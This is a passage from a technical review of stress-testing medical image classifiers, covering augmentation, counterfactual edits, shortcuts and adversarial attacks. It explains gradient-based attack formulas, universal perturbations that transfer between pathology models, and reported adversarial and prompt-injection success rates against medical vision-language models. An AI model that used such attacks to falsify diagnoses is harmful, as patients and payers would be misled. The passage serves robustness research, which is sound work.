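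When Samantha Santomartino presented the results at a conference, a representative of 16Bit asked how often such images occur in practice. She replied that some of the alterations were extreme, but rotated or badly exposed images were not uncommon and milder alterations also increased errors. The company's question was reasonable for upside-down hands, because a person would notice them at once and simple software could turn them the right way up before the model ran. Poor contrast is harder to spot and correct, so the smaller errors it causes probably matter more.

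The external dataset did not reveal these weaknesses because researchers had curated both datasets. If nearly every hand in an external dataset is upright and well exposed, a good result on it does not show how the model performs on rotated or poorly exposed images.

### Why training on altered images is not a cure

Young and colleagues had already tried the obvious remedy of including rotated, flipped and brightened images in the training data, a practice called data augmentation, but the same kinds of alteration still changed their models' answers. Their explanation is that an image can be altered in infinitely many ways, since it can be rotated by any angle, and training covers only some of them.

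The way training works may be a further reason for the changed answers. Augmentation made most scores fairly stable, with a median change in melanoma probability of only 1.4 percentage points, but a small change is enough if the score is already near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20.9% and a harmless mole scores 22% in one picture and 20% in another. The patient gets opposite answers, while the cross-entropy penalty, −log(1 − p), falls only from 0.248 to 0.223. The penalty for giving a real melanoma a score of 20% is 1.61. Training aims to reduce the penalty, which doesn't depend on the clinic's threshold, and removing such flips would barely reduce it. Many of the unreliable lesions changed classification under several different alterations, as one would expect if their scores were close to the threshold.

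The researchers also averaged the model's scores over several altered copies of each test image, but this did not improve the AUC. AUC measures how well the scores rank the images, so averaging might still have reduced the number of contradictory answers.

Training on altered images helps a model much more against the alterations it was trained on than against new ones. In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) measured the difference on 12 collections of small medical images. They designed alterations to suit each type of image, such as air bubbles on microscope slides and the black corners that a dermatoscope leaves in a photograph. Training on the same alterations raised a network's average AUC on altered images by 9.2 percentage points, from 84.1%. When they kept one family of alterations, such as blur, out of training and tested on that family, the gain was 4.0 points. The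 gain from a popular general-purpose augmentation method was 3.9 points.

A model trained on the same kinds of alteration used in a stress test can easily pass it without becoming much more reliable. *Iterations on a Classic A Robust Hand Horst* (2024) describes a new bone-age model with an average error of only 5.6 months on hand X-rays altered by the same software that had altered its training images. The result shows that the model learned to handle those alterations, which is useful, but it is weak evidence about how the model would handle others. Testers would do well to keep some kinds of alteration secret from the developers.

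### How strong the alteration should be

Many researchers apply each alteration at several strengths and plot performance against severity, because slightly dimming an X-ray affects almost no models, while making it nearly black causes all of them to fail.

In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) altered chest X-rays and images of skin lesions at six levels of severity. They raised and lowered brightness, contrast, sharpness and gamma (which adjusts the mid-tones), and added blur. The AUC stayed steady under most alterations, but sensitivity and the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold changed, often together. This can happen when, as in the previous section's example, a scanner adds the same amount to every score. A stress test that reports only AUC could therefore miss these changes, which matter most to a clinic.

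Islam and colleagues also compared convolutional networks, which build up their interpretation from small neighbourhoods of pixels, with vision transformers, which compare patches across the whole image. The transformers performed more consistently, even under alterations absent from training. But one of them, ViT, lost much of this advantage when the researchers skipped its initial training on everyday photographs, so that training may matter more than the network's design.

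Di Salvo and colleagues found a similar pattern with networks that had all been trained on everyday photographs first. Their measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis:

| Network | Unaltered images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 78.9% | 72.0% |
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% |

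The transformer scored about one point below DenseNet121 on unaltered images but almost 13 points above it on altered ones. Anyone choosing between these networks by their ordinary test scores would have had no warning of this reversal, which is the practical problem underspecification creates.

The altered-image scores in such a table do not predict accuracy in a hospital, because researchers choose the severities for other reasons. *MNIST-C* (2019), a benchmark of altered handwritten digits, set each severity at a level where existing models began to fail while a person could still read the digit. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it guarantees poor scores.

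In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make severity comparable across 40 alterations using the structural similarity index, which equals 1 when two images are identical. For each alteration, their software searches for the strength that brings similarity into a set band, from 0.90–0.98 at the mildest level to 0.50–0.59 at the most severe. However, alterations with equal similarity can differ in medical importance. Shifting a whole X-ray by a few pixels can lower the index substantially without hiding anything, while blotting out one small nodule hardly affects it.

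Estimating real harm also requires knowing how common each severity is. Suppose mild blur causes wrong answers in 2% of the images it affects and severe blur in 40%. If the two levels get equal weight, the model appears to fail 21% of the time. But if one image in ten at a hospital is mildly blurred and one in a thousand severely, blur causes wrong answers in

0.1 × 2% + 0.001 × 40% = 0.24%

of all images. A hospital could estimate these frequencies from its own archive, which would make a stress test far more informative than an average over arbitrary levels.

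The choice of alterations matters as well as their strength. The evidence supports including alterations specific to one type of imaging, such as light reflections in endoscopy, but doesn't show that they are generally more damaging than others. Cui and colleagues tested 40 alterations on models that outline organs and tumours, and nine of the 15 most damaging were of this kind. A test limited to blur and brightness would have missed many of the worst cases. They conclude that specialised alterations do disproportionate damage, but these made up 28 of the 40, so nine of 15 is no more than one would expect. In *MedMNIST-C*, the specialised alterations did relatively little harm to several of the networks.

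### Counterfactual images

A different scanner changes many features of an image together, including contrast, texture and how software sharpens edges, so researchers cannot easily imitate it by adjusting brightness. Stammel and colleagues instead trained a generative model to produce counterfactual images, which show how a real patient's image might look if one attribute, such as the scanner, were different.

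The generator is a type of autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a set of numbers called latent variables, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. Both also receive the image's known attributes, which for chest X-rays were the scanner's maker and the patient's recorded sex. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises storing more information than necessary in the latent variables. Since the decoder receives the scanner's maker separately, the latent variables can mainly describe what is particular to the patient, such as the shape of the ribs and heart.

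To convert an X-ray x from a Philips machine into one from the maker IDC, the software takes three steps:

1. Encode: it computes the latent variables z from x and the attribute "Philips".
2. Intervene: it replaces "Philips" with "IDC" and leaves z alone.
3. Decode: it builds a new image from z and "IDC".

Reusing the same latent variables, z, should keep the patient's anatomy in place. If the software drew new ones, it would produce an X-ray of a different, imaginary patient, and any change in the diagnosis might be due only to the different chest.

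"Counterfactual" has a second meaning in this field. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses it for an image changed just enough to make the classifier give a different answer. Such images help explain the classifier's decisions. In the stress test, by contrast, the researchers choose the change beforehand without knowing whether it will change the classifier's answer.

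### Do counterfactual images predict real failures?

Stammel and colleagues checked their method against real images. They trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one maker's machines, then measured how much average precision changed on three kinds of test image: images with simple alterations such as blur, counterfactual images imitating X-rays from another maker's machines, and real X-rays from those machines, taken from the matched groups described in the first section. Average precision is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity.

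The experiment used three network designs, three random seeds and two directions (Philips to IDC and the reverse), giving 18 classifiers, each with a predicted and a real change in performance. The researchers repeated it for recorded sex and for both attributes at once. In a version with mammograms, classifiers trained on images from one machine graded breast density on images from three others.

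| Change | Classifier results compared | Correlation with real change: counterfactual images | Correlation with real change: best simple alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-ray | 18 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Recorded sex, chest X-ray | 18 | 0.85 | about 0.47 |
| Scanner and sex, chest X-ray | 36 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Scanner, mammography | 27 | 0.69 | lower |

The correlation of 0.93 doesn't by itself show that the test can tell the nine classifiers in a group apart. Real performance fell when classifiers were switched to Philips images and rose when they were switched to IDC images, so the 18 results form two groups of nine. A test that predicts only these two directions will have a high correlation.

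Kendall's τ suggests that this happened. It is the share of classifier pairs that the test puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Of the 153 pairs, 81 contain one classifier from each group. If the test ordered all of those correctly and the other 72 at random, τ would be 81/153, or 0.53. The reported value was 0.49. The counterfactual images therefore showed which change of scanner would do harm, but apparently not which classifier it would harm least. For recorded sex, τ was 0.70, more than the two directions alone could produce, so those images did give some information about individual classifiers.

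Predicting the direction is still useful, and none of the simple alterations predicted the improvement on IDC images. The counterfactual images also came closer to the size of the drop on Philips images, with an average error of 0.017 in average precision, compared with at least 0.041 for the simple alterations. On IDC images, the counterfactual images had an average error of 0.032, about the same as blur. Stammel and colleagues tested each simple alteration at only one strength, and other strengths might have worked better.

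In mammography, the counterfactual images correctly predicted the direction of the change in performance for 96% of the combinations of model and scanner, but they underestimated the size of the drop. The underestimate was worst for the Senographe 2000D scanner. The simple alterations predicted almost no change on that scanner, so their error of 0.033 to 0.040 in AUC is roughly the size of the real drop. The counterfactual images had an error of 0.031, which means they probably revealed only a small part of it. A hospital should therefore not treat a small predicted drop as proof of safety.

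The method also needs images from the target scanner, so it can't help with a machine that has only just reached the market. The generator was trained on real IDC images, but it didn't need diagnoses for them. The method therefore suits a hospital that has many X-rays from a new machine but few confirmed cases of the disease. Such a hospital could also use the score alignment described in the previous section, but unlike counterfactual images, alignment can't reveal whether the model has become worse at ranking patients.

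Stammel and colleagues measured only average precision and AUC, neither of which depends on a threshold. Given what Islam and colleagues found, counting how often the score crosses the threshold between an original image and its counterfactual would be a valuable addition, and the images needed already exist.

The results of changing recorded sex are harder to interpret than those of changing the scanner. If the men and women in the training data differed in age or in how radiographers positioned them, the generator may have changed those features too. Stammel and colleagues accept this and describe the result as sensitivity to image features associated with sex.

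### Editing one part of an image

Some tests require a change to only part of the image. Most patients with a collapsed lung get a chest drain, a tube that removes the trapped air, and a classifier may learn to recognise the tube instead of the air. The direct test is to show it X-rays of patients whose lung has recovered but who still have the drain. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) had only 16 such images in their test set, so they made 628 by removing the signs of a collapsed lung from other X-rays.

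The researchers used a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a text description. The model was trained on 487,680 chest X-rays. To edit an X-ray, the software first finds noise from which the model can recreate the image, then runs the model from that noise with a new description, such as that of a normal chest.

Given only a description, the diffusion model may remove the drain along with the collapsed lung, because it too has learned that the two go together. RadEdit prevents this with two masks, which are outlines drawn on the image. At each step, the new description guides only the area inside the "edit" mask. The software then restores everything inside the "keep" mask, here the drain, to its original state. The rest of the image can adjust slightly, which avoids a visible seam around the edited area.

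Pérez-García and colleagues also edited X-rays of covid-19 patients. They had deliberately trained a classifier on positive cases from one source and negative cases from another, so that it could succeed by recognising the source. Removing the signs of covid-19 while keeping the marks of the source should turn a positive image into a negative one:

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary test | Accuracy on edited images |
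|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, positives and negatives from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| Covid-19, both from the same source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Collapsed lung, trained on data where drains and disease coincide | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung, also trained to outline the disease and drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. The ordinary tests contain both positive and negative cases, but the edited images are all negative, so the second column measures specificity. This difference hardly matters for a fall from 99.1% to 5.5%, which means the classifier still diagnosed covid-19 in nearly all the patients after its signs had been removed from the images.

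The second and fourth rows are controls. If the editing had left strange traces that confuse any classifier, or had failed to remove the disease, the better-trained classifiers should have failed too. The covid-19 control is convincing, but the collapsed-lung control is less so because accuracy still fell by 12 points. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute the drop to some remaining reliance on drains, but the editing may also have left part of the disease in some images.

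RadEdit also tests models that outline the lungs, by adding pacemakers and diseases to healthy X-rays. Adding a pacemaker lowered the score of a model trained mostly on healthy people from 97.4 to 85.0, where 100 is perfect overlap with the true outline. The score of a model trained on more varied patients fell from 95.5 to 87.3. Since both scores fell substantially, the edits themselves could account for part of the drop.

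RadEdit and the counterfactual method suit different purposes. RadEdit can edit images from hospitals that contributed nothing to the generator's training, but the tester must first suspect a particular failure and usually needs outlines of the disease or the device. The counterfactual method changes the whole image without outlines, but only for attributes recorded in the training data. Stammel and colleagues also validated the counterfactual method more directly, by comparing its predictions with real images from the other scanner. Pérez-García and colleagues validated RadEdit mainly through control classifiers and earlier studies that had found the same weaknesses in real patients.

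### When the generator changes too much

Any unintended change by the generator can look like a fault in the model under test. In *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation*, Matsuoka, Farina and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's image generator gpt-image-1 to remove labels and markers from 200 children's hand X-rays while preserving all anatomical details. The results looked realistic, but a bone-age model's average error rose from 6.26 months on the originals to 30.11 months on the edited images, mostly because the model overestimated the children's ages.

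The generator had altered the bones, but someone who trusted the edits would have concluded that the model depended on the labels. In some images, the generator had closed the growth plates, the gaps near the ends of a child's bones that disappear with age. Matsuoka and colleagues had allowed it to edit the whole image, without anything like RadEdit's "keep" mask. Its edits were also inconsistent. They made three edited versions of every X-ray, and the estimated ages for the same child had a standard deviation of almost nine months on average.

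A later experiment with a different generator went better. Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, used Nano Banana to remove markers from 200 chest X-rays, half of them showing pneumonia. A pneumonia classifier's AUC barely changed, from 0.965 to 0.967. They then added a small calcified scar, which is not a sign of pneumonia, to the normal X-rays only. The AUC fell to 0.957, and the classifier's average probability of "normal" for these patients fell from 75.4% to 72.1%.

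The first result is some evidence that the scar, rather than traces of the editing, caused the second result, but it isn't a complete control. In the first experiment, the researchers edited both the healthy and the diseased images, so a trace that raised every score equally would not have changed the AUC. In the second, they edited only the healthy images, so the same trace would have lowered the AUC.

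Nano Banana also put a watermark on the images it generated from scratch, and many of its chest X-rays showed too much of the body. A classifier trained on the raw generated X-rays had an AUC of 0.643 on a collection of real ones, compared with 0.792 when Peng and colleagues cropped the images first. In a stress test that compares clean originals with watermarked copies, the copies differ by the watermark as well as the intended change.

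Expert review helps but can't catch everything, because a high plausibility score is not evidence that an image shows the intended change. Specialists gave 77 of 95 edited retinal photographs at least 4 out of 5 for plausibility. Peng and colleagues generated pairs of neck-artery ultrasound images meant to show people of higher and lower body mass index. The images scored 4.00 out of 5 for plausibility, but the expert reviewer picked the right image in only 18 of the 34 pairs they answered, about as often as by guessing. This does not prove that the generator failed, because doctors might do no better with real ultrasound images.

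A better check is to use the generator to reconstruct an image without altering any attribute. With Stammel and colleagues' method, this means encoding a Philips image and decoding it as a Philips image. If the classifier's score changes, the generator is responsible, and the researchers can compare that change with the one they see after switching the scanner.

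## Adversarial tests of the worst case

In the stress tests described so far, researchers choose an alteration beforehand, such as blur, and measure its effect. In an adversarial test, an optimisation program uses the model's calculations to find the small change to an image that most increases the model's error. The altered image, called an adversarial example, often looks unchanged to a doctor, but the model gets it wrong.

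Random noise does far less harm than an adversarial pattern of the same strength. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added random noise to images of bowel tissue, and the accuracy of seven pathology models hardly changed. An optimised pattern with the same maximum strength cut one model's accuracy from 97.4% to 12.3%, close to the 11% or so expected from guessing among the nine tissue types.

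### How the search works

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss. An adversarial attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The simplest version takes one step:

x' = x + ε sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image, L is the loss for the correct diagnosis, and ∇L is the gradient, which lists how L responds to each pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of each response, so each pixel becomes brighter or darker by ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.02 is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

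Such small changes matter because they add up. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of d pixel values, with weights all of size w. Moving every value by ε in the harmful direction changes the score by εwd, whereas changes in random directions mostly cancel and typically shift it by only εw√d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the optimised change has about 388 times the typical effect of a random one.

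Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, and the harmful direction can change along the way. The iterated version therefore takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient each time:

x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α sign(∇L(x_t)))

The operator Π moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit. Other methods search for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, instead of fixing ε in advance.

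Robust accuracy at a given ε is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every change up to size ε. This is much stricter than the average over random alterations that Zhang and colleagues use, because one harmful change is enough to make an image count as a failure. Researchers can't test every change, so they report accuracy under a particular attack. That figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better search might find more failures.

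### Early results on medical images

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues trained classifiers for diabetic retinopathy, collapsed lungs and melanoma. They attacked each classifier by altering its input images in 20 steps, with an ε of 0.02. In the white-box test, they calculated the alterations with full access to the classifier. In the black-box test, they calculated them on a separately trained model of the same design, then gave the altered images to the original classifier. They also tried visible patches that covered part of the image.

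| Accuracy | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch cut from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Optimised patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

The white-box AUC was 0, meaning every diseased image scored below every healthy one. The models' average confidence in these wrong answers was 100%. The black-box results are less general than they look, because an outsider may not know the design of a commercial product. The patch control for chest X-rays is also weaker than its 92.1% accuracy suggests. Its AUC was only 0.539, so an ordinary patch had already made the classifier almost useless. Accuracy probably stayed high because most of the X-rays were healthy.

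Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, asked whether the network's design makes a difference. They trained a convolutional network (ResNet) and a vision transformer (ViT) to tell three types of kidney cancer apart on slides from 897 patients, then tested both on 249 patients from another source. On unaltered images, the two were equally good:

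| ε | AUC, ResNet | AUC, ViT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 0.960 | 0.958 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.944 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.908 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.827 |

The transformer was also more robust on stomach cancer, where the convolutional network's AUC fell from 0.782 to 0.000 at the highest of these attack strengths. Because of this robustness, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommended that pathology products use transformers.

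The recommendation goes further than the evidence, because the attacks were extremely weak. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.0015 is about 0.4 of one step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the altered image in that format would round the change away. At an ε of 0.1, the iterated attack changed the convolutional network's answer on 64% of image tiles and the transformer's on 61%, so the transformer's advantage had almost disappeared. A doctor who looked at three altered tiles began to notice the noise only at ε values of 0.13 to 0.19.

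### Foundation models and vision-language models

Most current pathology foundation models are transformers, but a 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that this design does not protect them from stronger attacks. They optimised one fixed pattern on a model called UNI2-h and added it to every image. The pattern also reduced the accuracy of models not used in the optimisation, from 97.2% to 25.5% for Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% for Prov-GigaPath. The two studies are compatible because Wang and colleagues used an ε of 20, presumably out of 255, which would make it about 50 times the strongest setting in the kidney-cancer table.

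The damage was smaller in a system that reads whole slides. Wang and colleagues tested SlideChat, a vision-language model (one that answers in text from images and text), with a pattern optimised on the model's own image-reading component. Accuracy over all diagnostic questions fell from 54.2% to 49.1%. This shows, as they claim, that the damage carries through to slide-level diagnosis, but five points is a modest loss for a model that was already wrong on nearly half the questions. Accuracy fell more, from 79.3% to 60.6%, on the clinically important question of whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors.

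Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, tested models on 18 images of confirmed cancers. White-box attacks on MedGemma, a medical model, succeeded more than 80% of the time. Attacks calculated on other models succeeded 44% of the time against GPT-5, 37% against MedGemma, 17% against Claude 4.1 Opus and 6% against Claude 4 Sonnet, but 18 cases are too few for a reliable ranking. The order was also different for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text or the image, with Claude 4.1 Opus the most vulnerable at 69%. A good result on one kind of attack is therefore no evidence about the other.

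A larger experiment also found that attacks can transfer to commercial models. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) altered the background of 1,000 medical images, but not the diseased area, and led GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to give plausible but wrong diagnoses. A language model assigned their main score, so the exact success rates are hard to compare with those based on a fixed list of diagnoses.

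### How a weak attack gives false reassurance

A high score in an adversarial test can mean that the model is robust or that the search for damaging inputs was poor. When Wang and colleagues attacked UNI2-h, its accuracy was 67.2% under the one-step method and 12.3% under their own attack. Someone who ran only the one-step test would have concluded that the model was fairly robust.

A defence can also hide the weakness from the search without removing it. For example, if software rounds pixel values before they reach the model, tiny changes have no effect on the loss and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The search then stalls, although harmful changes still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and got around seven of them by adapting the attack.

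The same thing happened in pathology eight years later. Blurring the images before analysis largely restored the accuracy of the models that Wang and colleagues had attacked. When they repeated the optimisation with the blur included, accuracy dropped sharply again. Tests of a defence therefore have to include attacks designed with that defence in mind. The blur also removed fine detail that pathologists need.

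Many researchers now use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. One of them does not use gradients, so a defence that merely hides the gradient is unlikely to score well, as *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) explains. But AutoAttack reveals almost no difference between ordinary models, because nearly all models without special training fall below 10% accuracy, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025). Testing at several attack strengths (ε) helps, because one model may fail at a quarter of the strength that another can withstand.

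### What defences cost

The main defence is adversarial training. At each step, the training program attacks the current model and teaches it the correct answers for the altered images. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise the average of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ no larger than ε

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on five collections of small medical images. Under AutoAttack, the ordinary networks classified almost no images correctly, while the adversarially trained ones classified 57% to 74% correctly. On unaltered images, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points.

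One explanation for adversarial vulnerability is that some pixel patterns do predict the diagnosis but reverse under tiny changes. To test this, researchers altered training images so that a network mistook each one for a randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that wrong class. To a person, the images would have looked simply mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on them reached 81.6% accuracy on real, correctly labelled pneumonia images, compared with 50% for guessing. It must have learned from the fragile patterns, since nothing else in the images matched the labels. Adversarial training discourages a model from using these patterns, so the model also loses the useful information they carry.

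The amount by which adversarial training reduces performance on unaltered images varies widely. In the pathology study, it lowered the convolutional network's AUC on these images only from 0.960 to 0.954 for kidney cancer and from 0.782 to 0.754 for stomach cancer. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design on everyday photographs. The average loss of accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the image collection and the type of attack. Papers on robust models rarely report this comparison, so their readers can't see how much accuracy was lost.

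For a clinic, the price may be too high. On retinal scans, adversarial training reduced the accuracy of Mouton and colleagues' network from 82.9% to 72.6%. Even if the trained network lost nothing more under attack and the ordinary one got every attacked image wrong, training would reduce the total number of errors only if attackers altered more than 12% of all images:

q × 72.6 > (1 − q) × 10.3, so q > 0.12

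The protection may not extend to stronger or different attacks either. At an ε of 0.0015, adversarial training cut the success rate of the iterated attack on the kidney-cancer network from 50% to 7%. At an ε of 0.1 it gave no protection, and the attack succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network also did no better than the ordinary one, and sometimes did worse, against AdvDrop, which removes fine detail from the image instead of adding noise. AdvDrop succeeded 69% to 76% of the time against the adversarially trained network, compared with 56% to 69% against the ordinary one.

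*SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) combined adversarial training with randomised smoothing, which bases the answer on many noisy copies of the image. Smoothing can guarantee that the answer will stay the same, but only if the total change to the image is below a certain size. The vision-language model was 84.45% accurate under attack, 59 percentage points more than without the defence.

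### Would anyone attack a diagnostic model?

Finlayson and colleagues think that someone would alter images to fool a diagnostic model, because diagnoses determine payments, but the attacks they describe are hypothetical. They mention a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If an insurer required a model to confirm each diagnosis before paying, such a doctor could alter the images. Substituting another patient's photograph would be simpler, but software could detect the swap by comparing the photograph with earlier images, whereas an adversarial change leaves the patient recognisable. A drug company could similarly alter the scans that decide a trial, and an insurer could make mild disease look healthy to avoid paying for surgery.

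Sceptics reply that real attackers don't work this way. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who could not identify any real attacker who calculated gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders have no access to a deployed model's gradients. Both papers are about network intrusion detection, so they are only indirect evidence about hospitals. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks on many kinds of system. It finds that academics carried out some of them without malice, that it is often unclear who else would want to, and that ordinary security measures would have dealt with much of the risk.

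The argument about access has weakened, since Wang and colleagues damaged models whose weights they had not used. It also doesn't apply to people who own both the model and the data. *Gradient-based enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning* points out that researchers could alter their data to make a model's results look better. This is a concern for external validation and another reason for independent investigators to hold the test images.

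The sceptics are probably right about the remedy, though. Finlayson and colleagues themselves suggest that scanners store a digital fingerprint of each image at capture, so that anyone can check later whether the image has been changed. This doesn't reduce diagnostic accuracy, although it can't detect a patch attached to the camera lens. Software to detect adversarial patterns is less practical. Wang and colleagues built a small detector that caught 99.7% of altered images and correctly passed 98.7% of clean ones, but if attackers had altered one image in 10,000, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be genuine.

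### Robust accuracy and real distribution shifts

Robust accuracy might be a useful guarantee even without attackers, because a model that is right under every change up to ε is also right under any noise or file compression that stays within ε. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) argues this for some common kinds of image damage, but reports that it fails for others. A new scanner can easily change many pixels by more than ε, and then the guarantee does not apply. A model with a robust accuracy of zero may also do well on a new scanner, because the scanner's changes aren't chosen to make the model fail.

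The largest comparison found no useful link. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models on everyday photographs. Accurate models tend to be more accurate everywhere, so the researchers first worked out how well a model should do on new photographs given its ordinary score, and then measured the difference:

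effective robustness = accuracy on new photographs − accuracy expected from the ordinary score

On a newly collected set of photographs, effective robustness correlated only weakly with resistance to adversarial attacks (−0.05) and with resistance to simple alterations such as blur (0.24).

In one partial exception, adversarially trained models beat expectations by 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another when Taori and colleagues counted a model's worst answer among neighbouring frames. Inconsistency between frames resembles a melanoma model contradicting itself on two pictures of the same mole. But where the researchers could compare models of the same design, the gain in consistency from adversarial training came with lower overall accuracy.

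Medical evidence is scarce and mixed. Mouton and colleagues found that adversarial training helped on blurred, noisy and otherwise altered images in four of their five collections. On retinal scans, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 60.9%. However, the alterations were artificial, the images were only 32 pixels wide, and ordinary training on similar alterations might have helped as much. Han and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, trained models on one public collection of real X-rays and tested them on 22,433 X-rays from another. The conventional adversarially trained model did worse than the ordinary one. A version that processed altered and unaltered images separately during training came close to the ordinary model, but was still slightly worse at recognising enlarged hearts, fluid in the lungs and partly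 collapsed lungs. This experiment is more relevant to a hospital worried about a change of scanner or patients, and it gives no reason to prefer the model with the higher robust accuracy.

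## Tests for shortcuts and for weak patient subgroups

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. A model that relies on one can do very well on an internal test set, because the same feature predicts the label there too. Shortcuts often harm one group of patients, such as those with an untreated collapsed lung. Researchers therefore look for shortcuts by checking which features a model uses and by scoring it separately on different patient groups.

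### How a shortcut raises the internal score

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of the difference was real, since most Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department. Labelling also contributed, because the software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

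Suppose a model trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH images can tell which hospital an image came from but can't detect pneumonia. If it assigns every patient the average risk of 10.3%, its average cross-entropy penalty is 0.33. If it instead assigns 34.2% to Mount Sinai patients and 1.2% to NIH patients, the penalty falls to 0.22. Because training reduces this penalty, it favours weights that identify the hospital.

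The AUC rises too. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia and 20% of those without. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, with ties counting half, has

AUC = ½ (1 + 0.91 − 0.20) ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues applied this rule, which does not use the content of the image, to their test images and measured an AUC of 0.861. Many published models have lower AUCs.

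### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The researchers trained the same network design on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. They then tested each version on new patients from every source:

| Trained on | AUC, NIH | AUC, Mount Sinai | AUC, NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
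| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The jointly trained model did far better than the others on the pooled test, but within each hospital it was no better than the model trained there alone. The pooled AUC is higher because about three quarters of the pairs used to calculate it contain patients from two different hospitals. To reach 0.931 overall, the model must have ranked about 98% of those pairs correctly, compared with 73% to 81% of the pairs within one hospital.

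Pooling the data did no visible harm in Indiana, where the joint model had the highest AUC of the three models. But its AUC there was 0.815, so it would have been a mistake to expect 0.931. The 0.815 estimate has a wide interval (0.745 to 0.885) because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia.

A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right made this easier but weren't necessary. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Training at a single hospital would not have removed the problem. Another network distinguished images taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department,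 with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different makers, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8%.

These recognition results show that the information is in the images. They don't show that a pneumonia model uses it, and for that the researchers ran a further experiment. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. Only the split between the hospitals differed:

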